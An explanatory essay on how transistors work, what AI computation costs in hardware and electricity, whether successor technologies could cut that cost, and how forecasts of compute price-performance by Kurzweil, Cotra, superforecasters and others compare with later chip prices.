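# Transistors, their possible successors and the future cost of computation

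## What a computation costs and what the transistor contributes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and practically every digital computer is built from transistors. An H100, the Nvidia chip that became the standard processor for artificial intelligence in 2023, holds about 80 billion of them. For about sixty years, manufacturers have made transistors smaller and the price of computation has fallen. Engineers have also built processors that work with light, superconducting circuits, quantum states and living neurons. Whether any of these could replace the transistor matters to forecasts of AI, because many forecasters extend the price trend of transistor chips to estimate when a computer with roughly the human brain's rate of computation will become cheap. A better technology might change that trend, and how much it could do so depends on what people are paying for when they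 buy computation.

### How a transistor switches, and how switches multiply

The transistors in computer chips are field-effect transistors. Each is a strip of semiconductor, usually silicon, with a contact at each end and a third electrode, the gate, separated from the middle of the strip by a thin insulator. A voltage on the gate pulls mobile charges into the strip, which lets current flow between the contacts. When the voltage is removed, the charges disperse and the current drops to a small leak.

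CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the standard way of building digital logic, pairs a transistor that conducts when the voltage on its gate is high with one that conducts when it is low. In the simplest pair, the inverter, both gates share one input wire. A high input connects the output to ground, so the output goes low, and a low input connects it to the supply voltage, so the output goes high. Since one of the two transistors is off in either state, almost no current flows straight from the supply to ground, and the circuit draws most of its energy when it changes state.

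Four transistors make a NAND gate, whose output is low only when both its inputs are high, and enough NAND gates can carry out any logical function. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 101 by 11 (five by three), the circuit multiplies 101 by each digit of 11, shifts the second result one place to the left and adds the two results. The sum of 101 and 1010 is 1111, which is fifteen. An AND gate can multiply two binary digits, since the product is 1 only if both digits are 1. A multiplier is therefore a grid of AND gates followed by rows of adders.

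Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with significant digits and an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Precision is the number of bits each number takes up. In the common 16-bit format, each number has 11 significant binary digits, so a multiplier needs 121 AND gates and roughly 110 one-bit adders. In a textbook design, that takes several thousand transistors, not counting the circuitry for exponents and rounding. The number of gates and adders grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, so a 4-bit multiplication needs only a small fraction as many transistors. A FLOP count is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the precision is stated.

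The multiplier is also a small part of the chip. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* that an H100 has about 80,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. The transistors outside the multiplier store numbers, move them and schedule the work.

### The energy of a switch and the Landauer limit

Switching a transistor means charging or discharging its gate, which takes an energy of about CV², where C is the capacitance of the gate (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the supply voltage. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 30 to 50 attojoules for one of today's most advanced transistors. An attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A digital multiply-accumulate, the multiplication plus addition that makes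 up most of the arithmetic in AI, uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone. A picojoule is a million attojoules. The operation uses far more energy than a single switching because it involves thousands of switchings and the wires between transistors also take energy. Fetching the numbers from memory can add hundreds of picojoules.

Physics sets a lower limit on part of this cost. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 3e-21 joules. Switching a present-day transistor once takes more than ten thousand times as much energy. Ordinary logic cannot get all the way down to the limit, because heat alone would randomly flip a switch operating near it. Mamaluy and colleagues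 put the practical minimum for error-free logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, roughly a hundredth of the energy a transistor takes to switch today.

### The cost equation, worked for an H100 in 2023

Energy is only one item on the bill. The full cost of a FLOP is:

cost per FLOP = (hardware price spread over its life + electricity and cooling + building, network and staff) / useful FLOP delivered

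All the terms on the right side of the equation cover the same period, such as one hour. Inverting the equation gives price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys with all costs included. People usually compare price-performance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Counting only useful computation can change the answer severalfold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say an H100 could reach about 4e15 FLOP/s in the best case, with low-precision numbers (8 bits on this chip), a shortcut that skips zeros, and every circuit busy. They expect an average nearer 1e15 and call even that optimistic. The lowest cloud price they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, but they assume that very large buyers would pay $2.50. That rent has to cover every item in the bracket plus the owner's profit. An hour at 1e15 FLOP/s is 3.6e18 FLOP, so at $2.50 an hour a dollar buys about 1.4e18 FLOP.

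They estimate electricity use by taking the chip's 700 watts, doubling it for the rest of the server, doubling it again for cooling, and halving it because the chip seldom runs at full power. That gives 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The energy share, the fraction of the total cost spent on electricity and cooling, is therefore 4 percent.

The essay's allowance for cooling, a factor of four, looks too generous today. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a whole facility built around newer Nvidia systems draws 2.44 times as much power as its graphics processing units (GPUs), the family of chips that includes the H100, draw at peak. With that factor, an average load of 71 percent and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the H100 still costs about 10 cents an hour to power.

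The estimate holds up less well when checked against energy per operation. 1.4 kilowatts for 1e15 FLOP/s is 1.4 picojoules per FLOP, while Mamaluy and colleagues give 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for systems of this class. Low precision and the optimistic rate of use may explain part of the difference. If the true rate of useful work is lower, every FLOP costs more, but energy's share of the cost hardly changes, since electricity and rent are both paid by the hour.

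### A current accelerator at late-2026 prices

Nvidia's B300 is a current accelerator, a chip specialized for AI arithmetic. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, an index kept by the startup Liquid Compute put its rent at $7.19 per chip-hour in late November 2026, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier. The chip's power draw can be estimated from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which reports that 50 megawatts supply about 24,000 GB300s, the same generation of GPU in a different server. That is 2.1 kilowatts each, or 17 to 20 cents of electricity an hour, depending on whether the 50 megawatts already include cooling. Electricity is therefore between 2 and 3 percent of the rent.

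Whether a dollar buys more computation than it did in 2023 depends on how many useful FLOP/s a B300 delivers. At $7.19 an hour, it would have to deliver 2.9e15, at the same precision, to match the price-performance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, and 1.5e15 to match what the $4.76 cloud price bought. If it delivered 2.5e15, a figure chosen only for illustration, a dollar would buy about 1.3e18 FLOP.

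These rents reflect scarcity as much as technology. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 in October 2026, close to the lowest price for the same chip in May 2023. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of that generation had agreed to pay up to double, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

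An owner's costs are a better guide to the technology. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, citing the Financial Times, gives a price of about $600,000 for a B300 system outside China. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million for an eight-chip server. If both mean eight-chip machines, each chip and its share of the server cost the buyer $75,000 to $150,000. Epoch AI spreads the price over the hardware's life by multiplying it by 0.24, the yearly payment that recovers one dollar of server cost with interest. At that rate, the hardware costs $2 to $4 an hour per chip, excluding buildings and staff.

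Epoch AI has also modeled an entire site, with one gigawatt of computing equipment based on Nvidia's GB200, the previous generation. The owner spends $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Using the institute's inputs, electricity comes to about $0.59 million of this, or 7 percent. If the equipment lasts three years, the yearly cost of the site rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion and the energy share falls below 5 percent, while with a seven-year life the share is about 8 percent. Customers pay far more than the owner spends. IREN, which rents out AI computing, has signed a five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

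| Hardware and basis | Total | Electricity | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (the chip before the H100), 2023 rent, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | $1.00 an hour | $0.10 | 10% |
| H100, assumed large-scale price, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | $2.50 an hour | $0.10 | 4% |
| H100, lowest cloud price of May 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | $4.76 an hour | $0.10 | 2% |
| GB200 site, owner's cost, Epoch AI | $8.5M per MW a year | $0.59M | 7% |
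| B300, November 2026 rent, The Business Times | $7.19 an hour | $0.17–0.20 | 2–3% |
| IREN five-year contract, Benzinga, with Epoch AI's electricity inputs | $22M per MW a year | $0.59M | 3% |

Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) quotes a McKinsey estimate that power costs are at most 7.6 percent of a data center's capital expenditure. This looks similar to the numbers in this table but does not belong with them, because capital expenditure leaves out running costs.

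### What a device that used no energy would save

On the H100 figures, a switch that cost the same to make as a transistor but used no energy would reduce the total from $2.50 an hour to $2.40, or by 4 percent. If energy has a share s of the cost and a new device cuts energy use by a factor g, the new total is (1 − s + s/g) times the old one. With s at 4 percent, a tenfold improvement in efficiency saves 3.6 percent. If the zero-energy switch raised all the other costs by 5 percent, computation would become slightly more expensive. Halving those other costs, with no change in energy use, would save 48 percent.

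The electricity bill understates what a cool-running device could save, because a data center needs its wiring and chillers only because its chips draw power and give off heat. An older engineering post, Perspectives' *Cost of Power in Large-Scale Data Centers*, attributes 82 percent of the cost of data-center infrastructure to power distribution and cooling. If infrastructure made up 15 percent of the total cost (again only an illustration), a device that gave off no heat would save another 12 points, for a total saving of about 16 percent. That is worth having but far short of an order of magnitude. At a site that cannot get a bigger grid connection, a more efficient chip would also let the owner sell more computation from the same megawatts, though the owner would still have to buy the extra chips.

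Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that if manufacturing costs fell a hundredfold, electricity would become the dominant cost of computation. On their H100 numbers, cutting everything except electricity by that much leaves 2.4 cents of other costs and 10 cents of electricity, so electricity makes up about 80 percent of the total. Hardware prices could fall some of the way without any new invention. Observer reports a gross margin of 74.8 percent at Nvidia, so the company keeps about three quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. If competition cut the price of a $75,000 B300 by that proportion, the hardware would cost its owner about 50 cents an hour, and electricity could make up as much as a quarter of the bill. A new technology would have to beat that lower price too, since Nvidia can afford to cut its prices.

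### Three meanings of "beyond the transistor"

Proposals to move beyond the transistor differ in what they replace, and so in which part of the equation they can change.

Some proposals keep the transistor but make it from new materials. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a laboratory device made of tungsten diselenide and tin diselenide, two semiconductors that form sheets a few atoms thick. It still has a gate that turns a current on and off, and a designer could still build NAND gates and multipliers from it. The gain would come mostly from using less energy each time the device switches, and they describe candidates of this kind as struggling to achieve twofold improvements. Electricity is 4 percent of the cost of a computation, so halving the energy of every switch would save 2 percent, unless the new transistors were also smaller or cheaper to make.

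Many of the alternatives that companies announce are ordinary transistors used in new ways. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells, are the clearest example. Mamaluy and colleagues observe that the existing platforms are digital CMOS and cannot exceed its limits at the level of the single device. These chips save energy by leaving circuits idle until a pulse arrives and by moving less data, so the advantage depends on the task. A more radical design is an analog circuit of two transistors and one capacitor, which performs a multiply-accumulate with a handful of charge transfers instead of thousands of switching events. Mamaluy and colleagues put its energy use at 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousand attojoules), at least a hundred times below that of today's complete systems. However, their figure for the circuit covers only the device level,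 and the transistors would need retuning to respond smoothly. Such designs deserve more attention than their familiar parts suggest, because using fewer transistors per operation could lower the hardware cost of a FLOP as well as its energy use, and hardware accounts for most of the spending.

The remaining proposals replace transistors with other devices, such as optical components, superconducting junctions, quantum bits, cultured neurons or strands of DNA. The physics of the field-effect transistor doesn't set the limits of these devices, and its switching energy and manufacturing cost don't apply to them. Most of them still need conventional chips to store data, feed it in and read out the result, so the energy use and manufacturing cost of those chips must be counted too.

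## What cost forecasts assume about future hardware

Anyone forecasting the price of computation decades ahead must decide how to account for technologies that might replace the transistor. Some forecasters fit a single curve to every computing technology since 1900 and extend it, so their forecasts already include a successor. Others extend only the rate at which chips have improved. Over 15 years, the two methods can give results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

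### One curve through every computing technology

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized a graph of calculations per second per $1,000 since about 1900. It starts with mechanical calculators and continues through relays (switches moved by electromagnets), vacuum tubes (which control a current inside an evacuated glass bulb), individual transistors and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The curve bends upward, which means the computing speed that $1,000 buys has been doubling in less and less time. Kurzweil's theory is that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and that a new one takes over before progress stops.

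Hans Moravec, a roboticist, extended a similar graph in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. The economist William Nordhaus assembled an even longer record for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion over arithmetic done by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Nordhaus was documenting the past, but forecasters may be tempted to extrapolate from such a long series.

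A 2023 forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, updates Kurzweil's graph with AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s. The post's long-run curve has a current doubling time of 0.93 years, while studies of recent chips find two to three years. Computation becomes about 10 times cheaper by 2030 if the recent chip trend continues, and about 1,000 times cheaper if the long-run curve does. The thousandfold figure is rough because the writer read it off the graph by eye. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give a factor of about 180 over seven years.

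### Forecasts built on the record of chips

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used biology, mainly the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then asked when someone could afford it. She assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after growing by six orders of magnitude. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that this is half as many orders of magnitude as it grew in the previous sixty years.

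According to that essay's summary of Cotra, foreseeable improvements multiply to a factor of 144 over about 20 years. Better transistors contribute only a factor of 3. Designing chips specifically for deep learning, the method behind current AI, contributes a factor of 6. The other three items contribute a factor of 2 each, mostly because chips get cheaper once designs change less often. For example, manufacturers can then spread their research costs over more years, and buyers can use each chip for longer.

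A factor of 144 is a little over two orders of magnitude, which leaves nearly four of the six to come from sources Cotra couldn't itemize. In passages that Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra wrote of a possible "transition to an exotic form of hardware". She considered optical computing the nearest candidate, with three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing further off. She also gave weight to the older, faster price trend because it had lasted through more than one change of hardware. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists new paradigms such as optical computing among the things Cotra ignored. That seems too harsh, because her ceiling leaves room for a successor, though her single curve doesn't show how much of the gain would depend on one. She called her hardware prices the forecasts most likely to be "knowably mistaken"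 and had interviewed no hardware experts, but she trusted the prices to about 2040.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered. Hadshar converts their median forecast for 2024 to 7e17 FLOP per dollar, compared with 3.8e18 for 2025 in Cotra's 2022 update. Hadshar also infers that the superforecasters expected prices to halve every 4.1 years until 2050. If both trends hold, a dollar in 2050 will buy about 70 times as much computation on Cotra's numbers as on the superforecasters'.

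Part of the gap arises because the question covered retail prices and left out savings specific to AI. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference to views about new technologies such as optical computing. One team of forecasters thought that a revolutionary technology could end a plateau and bring back doubling every one or two years, while another noted that new technology might raise prices.

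Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect computation to become 10 to 100 times cheaper within about 15 years, mostly through better chip design. They estimate that today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. The table shows how long hardware would take to match the brain's cost-efficiency if it kept improving at each forecast's rate.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Gain over 15 years | Time to gain five orders of magnitude |
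|---|---|---|---|
| Long curve, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* | 0.93 years | 70,000× | 15 years |
| Cotra, from Hadshar | 2.5 years | 64× | 42 years |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2.3 to 4.5 years (implied) | 10× to 100× | 38 to 75 years |
| Superforecasters, from Hadshar | 4.1 years | 13× | 68 years |

The chip-based forecasts differ less than the disputes between their supporters suggest. The long curve is the outlier, and if it held, the whole gap would close before 2043.

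### A forecast for transistors or for computation

An estimate of what transistor computing will cost in 2043 predicts the cost of computation only if no cheaper technology has arrived by then. Critics of chip-based forecasts argue that the probability of a cheaper technology should be estimated separately. According to the 2023 post on the long curve, trends drawn from recent years "will only capture one paradigm". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument against Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that he thought that if the current approach would succeed only in the 2050s, people would work hard to find a new one and probably succeed sooner. Yudkowsky's argument was about AI in general, but a plateau in chip prices would give hardware companies a similar incentive to look for alternatives.

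The objection can be written as an equation, where the target is some price that computation has to reach by a given date:

P(target met) = P(successor) × P(target met, given a successor) + P(no successor) × P(target met, given no successor)

A forecast based only on chips gives the chance of reaching the cost target without a successor to the transistor. Leaving out successors does little harm if one is very unlikely, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that it is. They consider quantum, optical and biological hardware, and Sanders worked on magnetic, quantum, photonic and reversible computing during his doctorate. They require about five orders of magnitude of improvement from a successor and put the chance of one reaching global scale by 2043 below 1 percent. At that estimate, even a successor certain to meet the target would add less than one percentage point to the total probability. A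 critic has to show that 1 percent is too low, since at 10 percent a successor could add as much as ten points.

Their requirement of five orders of magnitude can also be challenged. It is the gap at their central estimate of how much computation AI needs, but they consider that estimate uncertain by four orders of magnitude in either direction. If AI needed a hundredth of the central estimate, the gap would shrink to three orders of magnitude. A hundredfold improvement in chips would still not close it, but a successor a thousand times better than today's chips would. A probability that counts only successors meeting the five-order requirement therefore leaves out some that could be enough.

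### How much the long curve says about successors

The long curve contains five technologies but only three changes of device: from mechanical parts to relays, from relays to vacuum tubes, and from tubes to transistors. The integrated circuit is made of transistors, so it changed how manufacturers made and connected switches but not the switch itself. Computer builders made all three changes between the late 1930s and about 1960, and nothing has replaced the transistor since. It is hard to get a reliable probability of another change from so few cases, all from the industry's early years. If changes came at random at a constant average rate, three in 123 years would imply a 39 percent chance of at least one in the next 20 years, but the same rate would also have produced one or two since 1960.

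Most of the growth since 1960 has therefore come from transistors, but the pace has varied. AI Impacts summarizes work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), who found that the instructions per second a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years on average. Growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to tenfold every 3.5 years, and neither change involved a new kind of device. The break in the trend that Nordhaus found is better evidence for the critics. It came as relays and vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical calculation, so a new device can break a trend, at least when it replaces a mechanical one.

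Performance per dollar has also taken longer to double in recent decades, whereas the long curve requires doubling times to shrink. A former chip designer, replying to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, calculated that the first hundredfold gain from 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending with the RX 7600 took eleven. Those intervals correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. He expects the industry to need a new substrate eventually, once transistors become too hard to shrink, but he thinks the change "will slow the exponential for a bit".

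Even the latest points on the graph are uncertain. The post lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, at 83 trillion operations per second. Another commenter gives a peak of 1,321 trillion for the same card when it uses its specialized matrix circuits, 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. The choice between these figures moves the point by a factor of 16, which is more than the improvement the chip trend predicts by 2030.

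Supporters of the curve make two further arguments. The first is that every successor looked impractical until better materials made it work, so the next one will look like a fringe idea today. That may well be true, but the technologies that failed also looked impractical, and the graph shows only those that succeeded. The second, which the post's writer makes in the replies, is that chips could become much cheaper without becoming much faster. Nvidia's margins leave room for this, but AMD, which made the card at the end of the curve, has less room to cut prices. Its operating income in 2023 was only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion. In any case, cheaper chips would be a reason to expect better price-performance from transistors, not to expect a successor.

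### How the forecasts compare with later prices

Moravec's forecast did well without any new device, since transistors delivered the whole gain in computing per dollar. At the RX 7600's price, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2023, close to the 10¹⁴ instructions per second that he expected from cheap machines in the 2020s, though an instruction and a FLOP are not quite equivalent. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that about $1,000 would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by around 2020, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By that standard, the RX 7600 was still short by a factor of about 125 in 2023, and the RTX 4090 by a factor of 12 even on its most favorable figure.

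The chip-based forecasts started from wrong estimates of current costs. In 2022 Cotra explained that her original reference chip was already out of date and that its replacement was two to three times more powerful per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than she had assumed, and they kept their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. Together, these corrections amount to a factor of 6 to 14, or roughly six to nine years of progress at the rate she assumed. The superforecasters made a similar mistake. Hadshar reports that five of the eight forecasters on one team had relied on outdated data, and that some predicted future prices higher than those already available. By 2023, both forecasts were inaccurate when compared with Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar. Cotra's was closer, and the estimate lay outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval.

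Cotra's forecast for 2025 is a reasonable estimate of what computation costs a large owner of hardware, but it is too optimistic for renters. If a B300 delivers 2.5e15 useful FLOP/s, the illustrative figure used earlier, a dollar of rent in November 2026 buys about 1.3e18 FLOP. That is nearly twice what the superforecasters expected for 2024 and a third of the 3.8e18 that Cotra expected for 2025. An owner paying $2 to $4 an hour for the hardware gets 2.3e18 to 4.5e18 FLOP per dollar before the cost of buildings and staff, a range that includes Cotra's figure.

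The long curve has been the least accurate forecast since 2023. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, a dollar should have bought about 14 times as much computation in November 2026 as in May 2023. If the baseline is the lowest H100 cloud price of May 2023, a B300 at $7.19 an hour would have to deliver about 2e16 useful FLOP/s to match that growth. At 2.5e15 useful FLOP/s, the gain is only 1.7-fold, which is also below the threefold gain that the chip trend implies. The chip shortage explains part of the shortfall, but its effect on prices still counts because price-performance depends on what buyers pay.

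Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, which she first centered on 2050, now looks late to many people, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers train an equally capable system with less computation. She expected about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a comparison with Epoch AI's data, finds that she was close on both hardware prices and spending.

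### The upper tail

A chip trend that has held for a few years can still be an incomplete forecast for several decades, because it leaves out possible successors to the transistor. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that chips improve a hundredfold and a 10 percent chance that a successor brings a 100,000-fold gain. The median outcome is still a hundredfold gain, but the average is about 10,000-fold. If the successor has only a 1 percent chance, the average is about 1,100-fold, eleven times the gain from chips alone. A company deciding what to build next year can safely plan around the median, but an estimate of how early brain-scale computation might become cheap also needs to account for unlikely, much larger gains.

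*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's distribution for the computation needed to train transformative AI spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yet she used a single value for the time it takes prices to halve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the model as overconfident for this reason, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The tournament handled uncertainty better by asking each forecaster for a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. One team named a breakthrough in optical hardware as the strongest argument for very low prices. A chip-based forecast could also account for uncertainty by keeping its trend as the central estimate and stating separately how likely a successor is, when it might arrive and how much it would improve price-performance.

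## How much cheaper transistor computing can still become

Forecasting chip prices by extending the past trend means assuming that the same kinds of improvement will continue. Chips became cheaper because manufacturers fitted more transistors onto each one and ran them faster, and because designers arranged the transistors better for AI arithmetic and used numbers with fewer bits. Some of these improvements are nearly exhausted. Others could still make chips much more energy efficient, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.

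### The price trend of AI chips

Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid. After inflation, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Fifteen years of growth at that rate would make computation about 400 times cheaper, while the low and high ends of the interval would make it 100 and 2,000 times cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect it to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, so even the slowest of these rates would reach the top of their range.

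Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. Over the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and the GB300, the average pace was also a doubling about every 1.7 years. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance.

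The series ends before the chip shortage of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed 49 percent as the current rate in November 2026, although the price of renting a B300 had risen by more than half in the previous year. Profit margins also affect the comparison between companies. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

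Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as four 4-bit operations. This adjustment is too small, because the number of transistors in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. A designer can therefore raise a chip's score by replacing 16-bit multipliers with 4-bit ones, without improving its transistors. The B300, for example, scores 50 percent higher on its 4-bit operations than on its 8-bit ones.

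### Density, clock speed, precision and design

An H100 server performs 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100 server. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute this to a factor of about 1.5 from density, 1.4 from clock speed, and another 1.5 from the number of operations per transistor in each clock cycle. The server's price also rose by half, so a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computation but no more transistors. The gain from clock speed is unlikely to recur often. Clock speed had fallen by 10 percent in the previous generation, and processors have topped out at 1 to 5 gigahertz since the mid-2000s.

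The two generations since the H100 show a different pattern. Nvidia lists 208 billion transistors for the B300, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports 336 billion for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The 50 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in that headline assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. The table gives peak rates without it. The table's 16-bit rate for the B300 is half the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, because that figure appears to include skipped zeros.

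| Chip | Transistors | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 billion | 1.0 | 2 | none |
| B300 | 208 billion | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 336 billion | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

At 8 bits, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and has 2.6 times as many transistors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both chips on closely related processes, but the B300 joins two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one. All of the gain at equal precision therefore comes from using more silicon. Nvidia advertises a 7.5-fold gain by comparing 4-bit operations on the B300 with 8-bit operations on the H100, so a factor of three comes from the lower precision.

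Rubin's 16-bit rate is four times the H100's, with 4.2 times the transistors, so the number of 16-bit operations per transistor has not improved in two generations. The number of 8-bit operations per transistor has doubled. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chip design to be the most promising source of further gains, at about 50 percent every three years, which looks about right for low-precision work. But precision cannot keep falling. It can be halved only twice more from 4 bits, to 2 and then to 1, and neural networks may not tolerate either step.

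### The price of a transistor

Chipmakers name each manufacturing process generation after a length in nanometers, though that length no longer matches any part of the transistor. Each new generation made transistors cheaper until the 28-nanometer generation, which TSMC was mass-producing by 2012. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a chip-technology company, found in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nanometers. Milind Shah of Google later reached the same conclusion.

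Apple's purchases, however, suggest that transistors continued to get cheaper well after 28 nanometers. According to TechSpot, Apple paid $5,000 in 2013 for each 28-nanometer wafer, the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips, and $18,000 for a recent 3-nanometer one. The older processor has a billion transistors and the newer one 20 billion, on chips that both measure roughly 100 square millimeters. The silicon for a billion transistors therefore cost about $7 in 2013 and $1.30 on the newer process. Another TechSpot article puts the price of a 28-nanometer wafer at about $3,000 in 2014, in which case the cost would still have fallen roughly threefold.

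The decline in cost per transistor now seems to be over. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites reports that a wafer costs $18,000 to $20,000 at 3 nanometers, about $30,000 on N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process, and up to $45,000 on A16, the process after N2. Dividing these prices by wafer area and by the densities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list gives $1.10 to $1.30 per billion transistors at 3 nanometers and about $1.70 at 2 nanometers. On A16, with a density 10 percent above N2's, the cost would be about $2.40. These figures don't account for defective chips.

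Much of the increase comes from the factories. TechSpot reports that the consulting firm IBS estimates the cost of a 2-nanometer plant that makes 50,000 wafers a month at $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3-nanometer plant. Spread over five years of full production, that cost adds over $9,000 to each wafer.

Expensive transistors matter less for AI chips than one would expect from these numbers. IBS estimates that a 4- or 5-nanometer wafer costs half as much as a 2-nanometer one, so a wafer of H100s would cost about $15,000. Roughly 60 H100s fit on a wafer, which works out to $250 each before accounting for defects. Epoch AI puts the chip's selling price at $26,000 to $30,000, and the rest of that price pays for memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's margin. A denser process can therefore still lower the price of computation if it lets one accelerator do the work of two, even when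 each transistor costs more.

### New transistor shapes, stacking and packaging

N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors. In the previous FinFET design, the gate covers three sides of an upright silicon fin. In the new design, the current flows through thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one, so it can shut off the current more completely in a shorter transistor. TSMC advertises 25 to 30 percent less power than its 3-nanometer process at the same speed, or 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, with about 15 percent more transistors per unit area.

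A16 adds backside power delivery, which Intel already uses in its 18A process. Chips have traditionally carried power and signals in the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Moving the power lines below the transistors leaves more room for signals and shortens the current's path. TSMC claims that A16 cuts power by another 15 to 20 percent. Together, the two steps would cut power by about 40 percent, while the price per transistor roughly doubles. If energy makes up 4 percent of the cost of a computation, the power saving lowers that cost by 1.6 percent. Buyers who can't get enough power from the grid may still want such chips.

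TSMC announced in 2025 that A14, planned for 2028, would have at least 20 percent more transistors per unit area than N2 and use up to 30 percent less power. This increase in density is far smaller than the doublings of earlier generations. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the distance between neighboring gates shrinks from 48 nanometers to only 38 by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise by a factor of 1.6.

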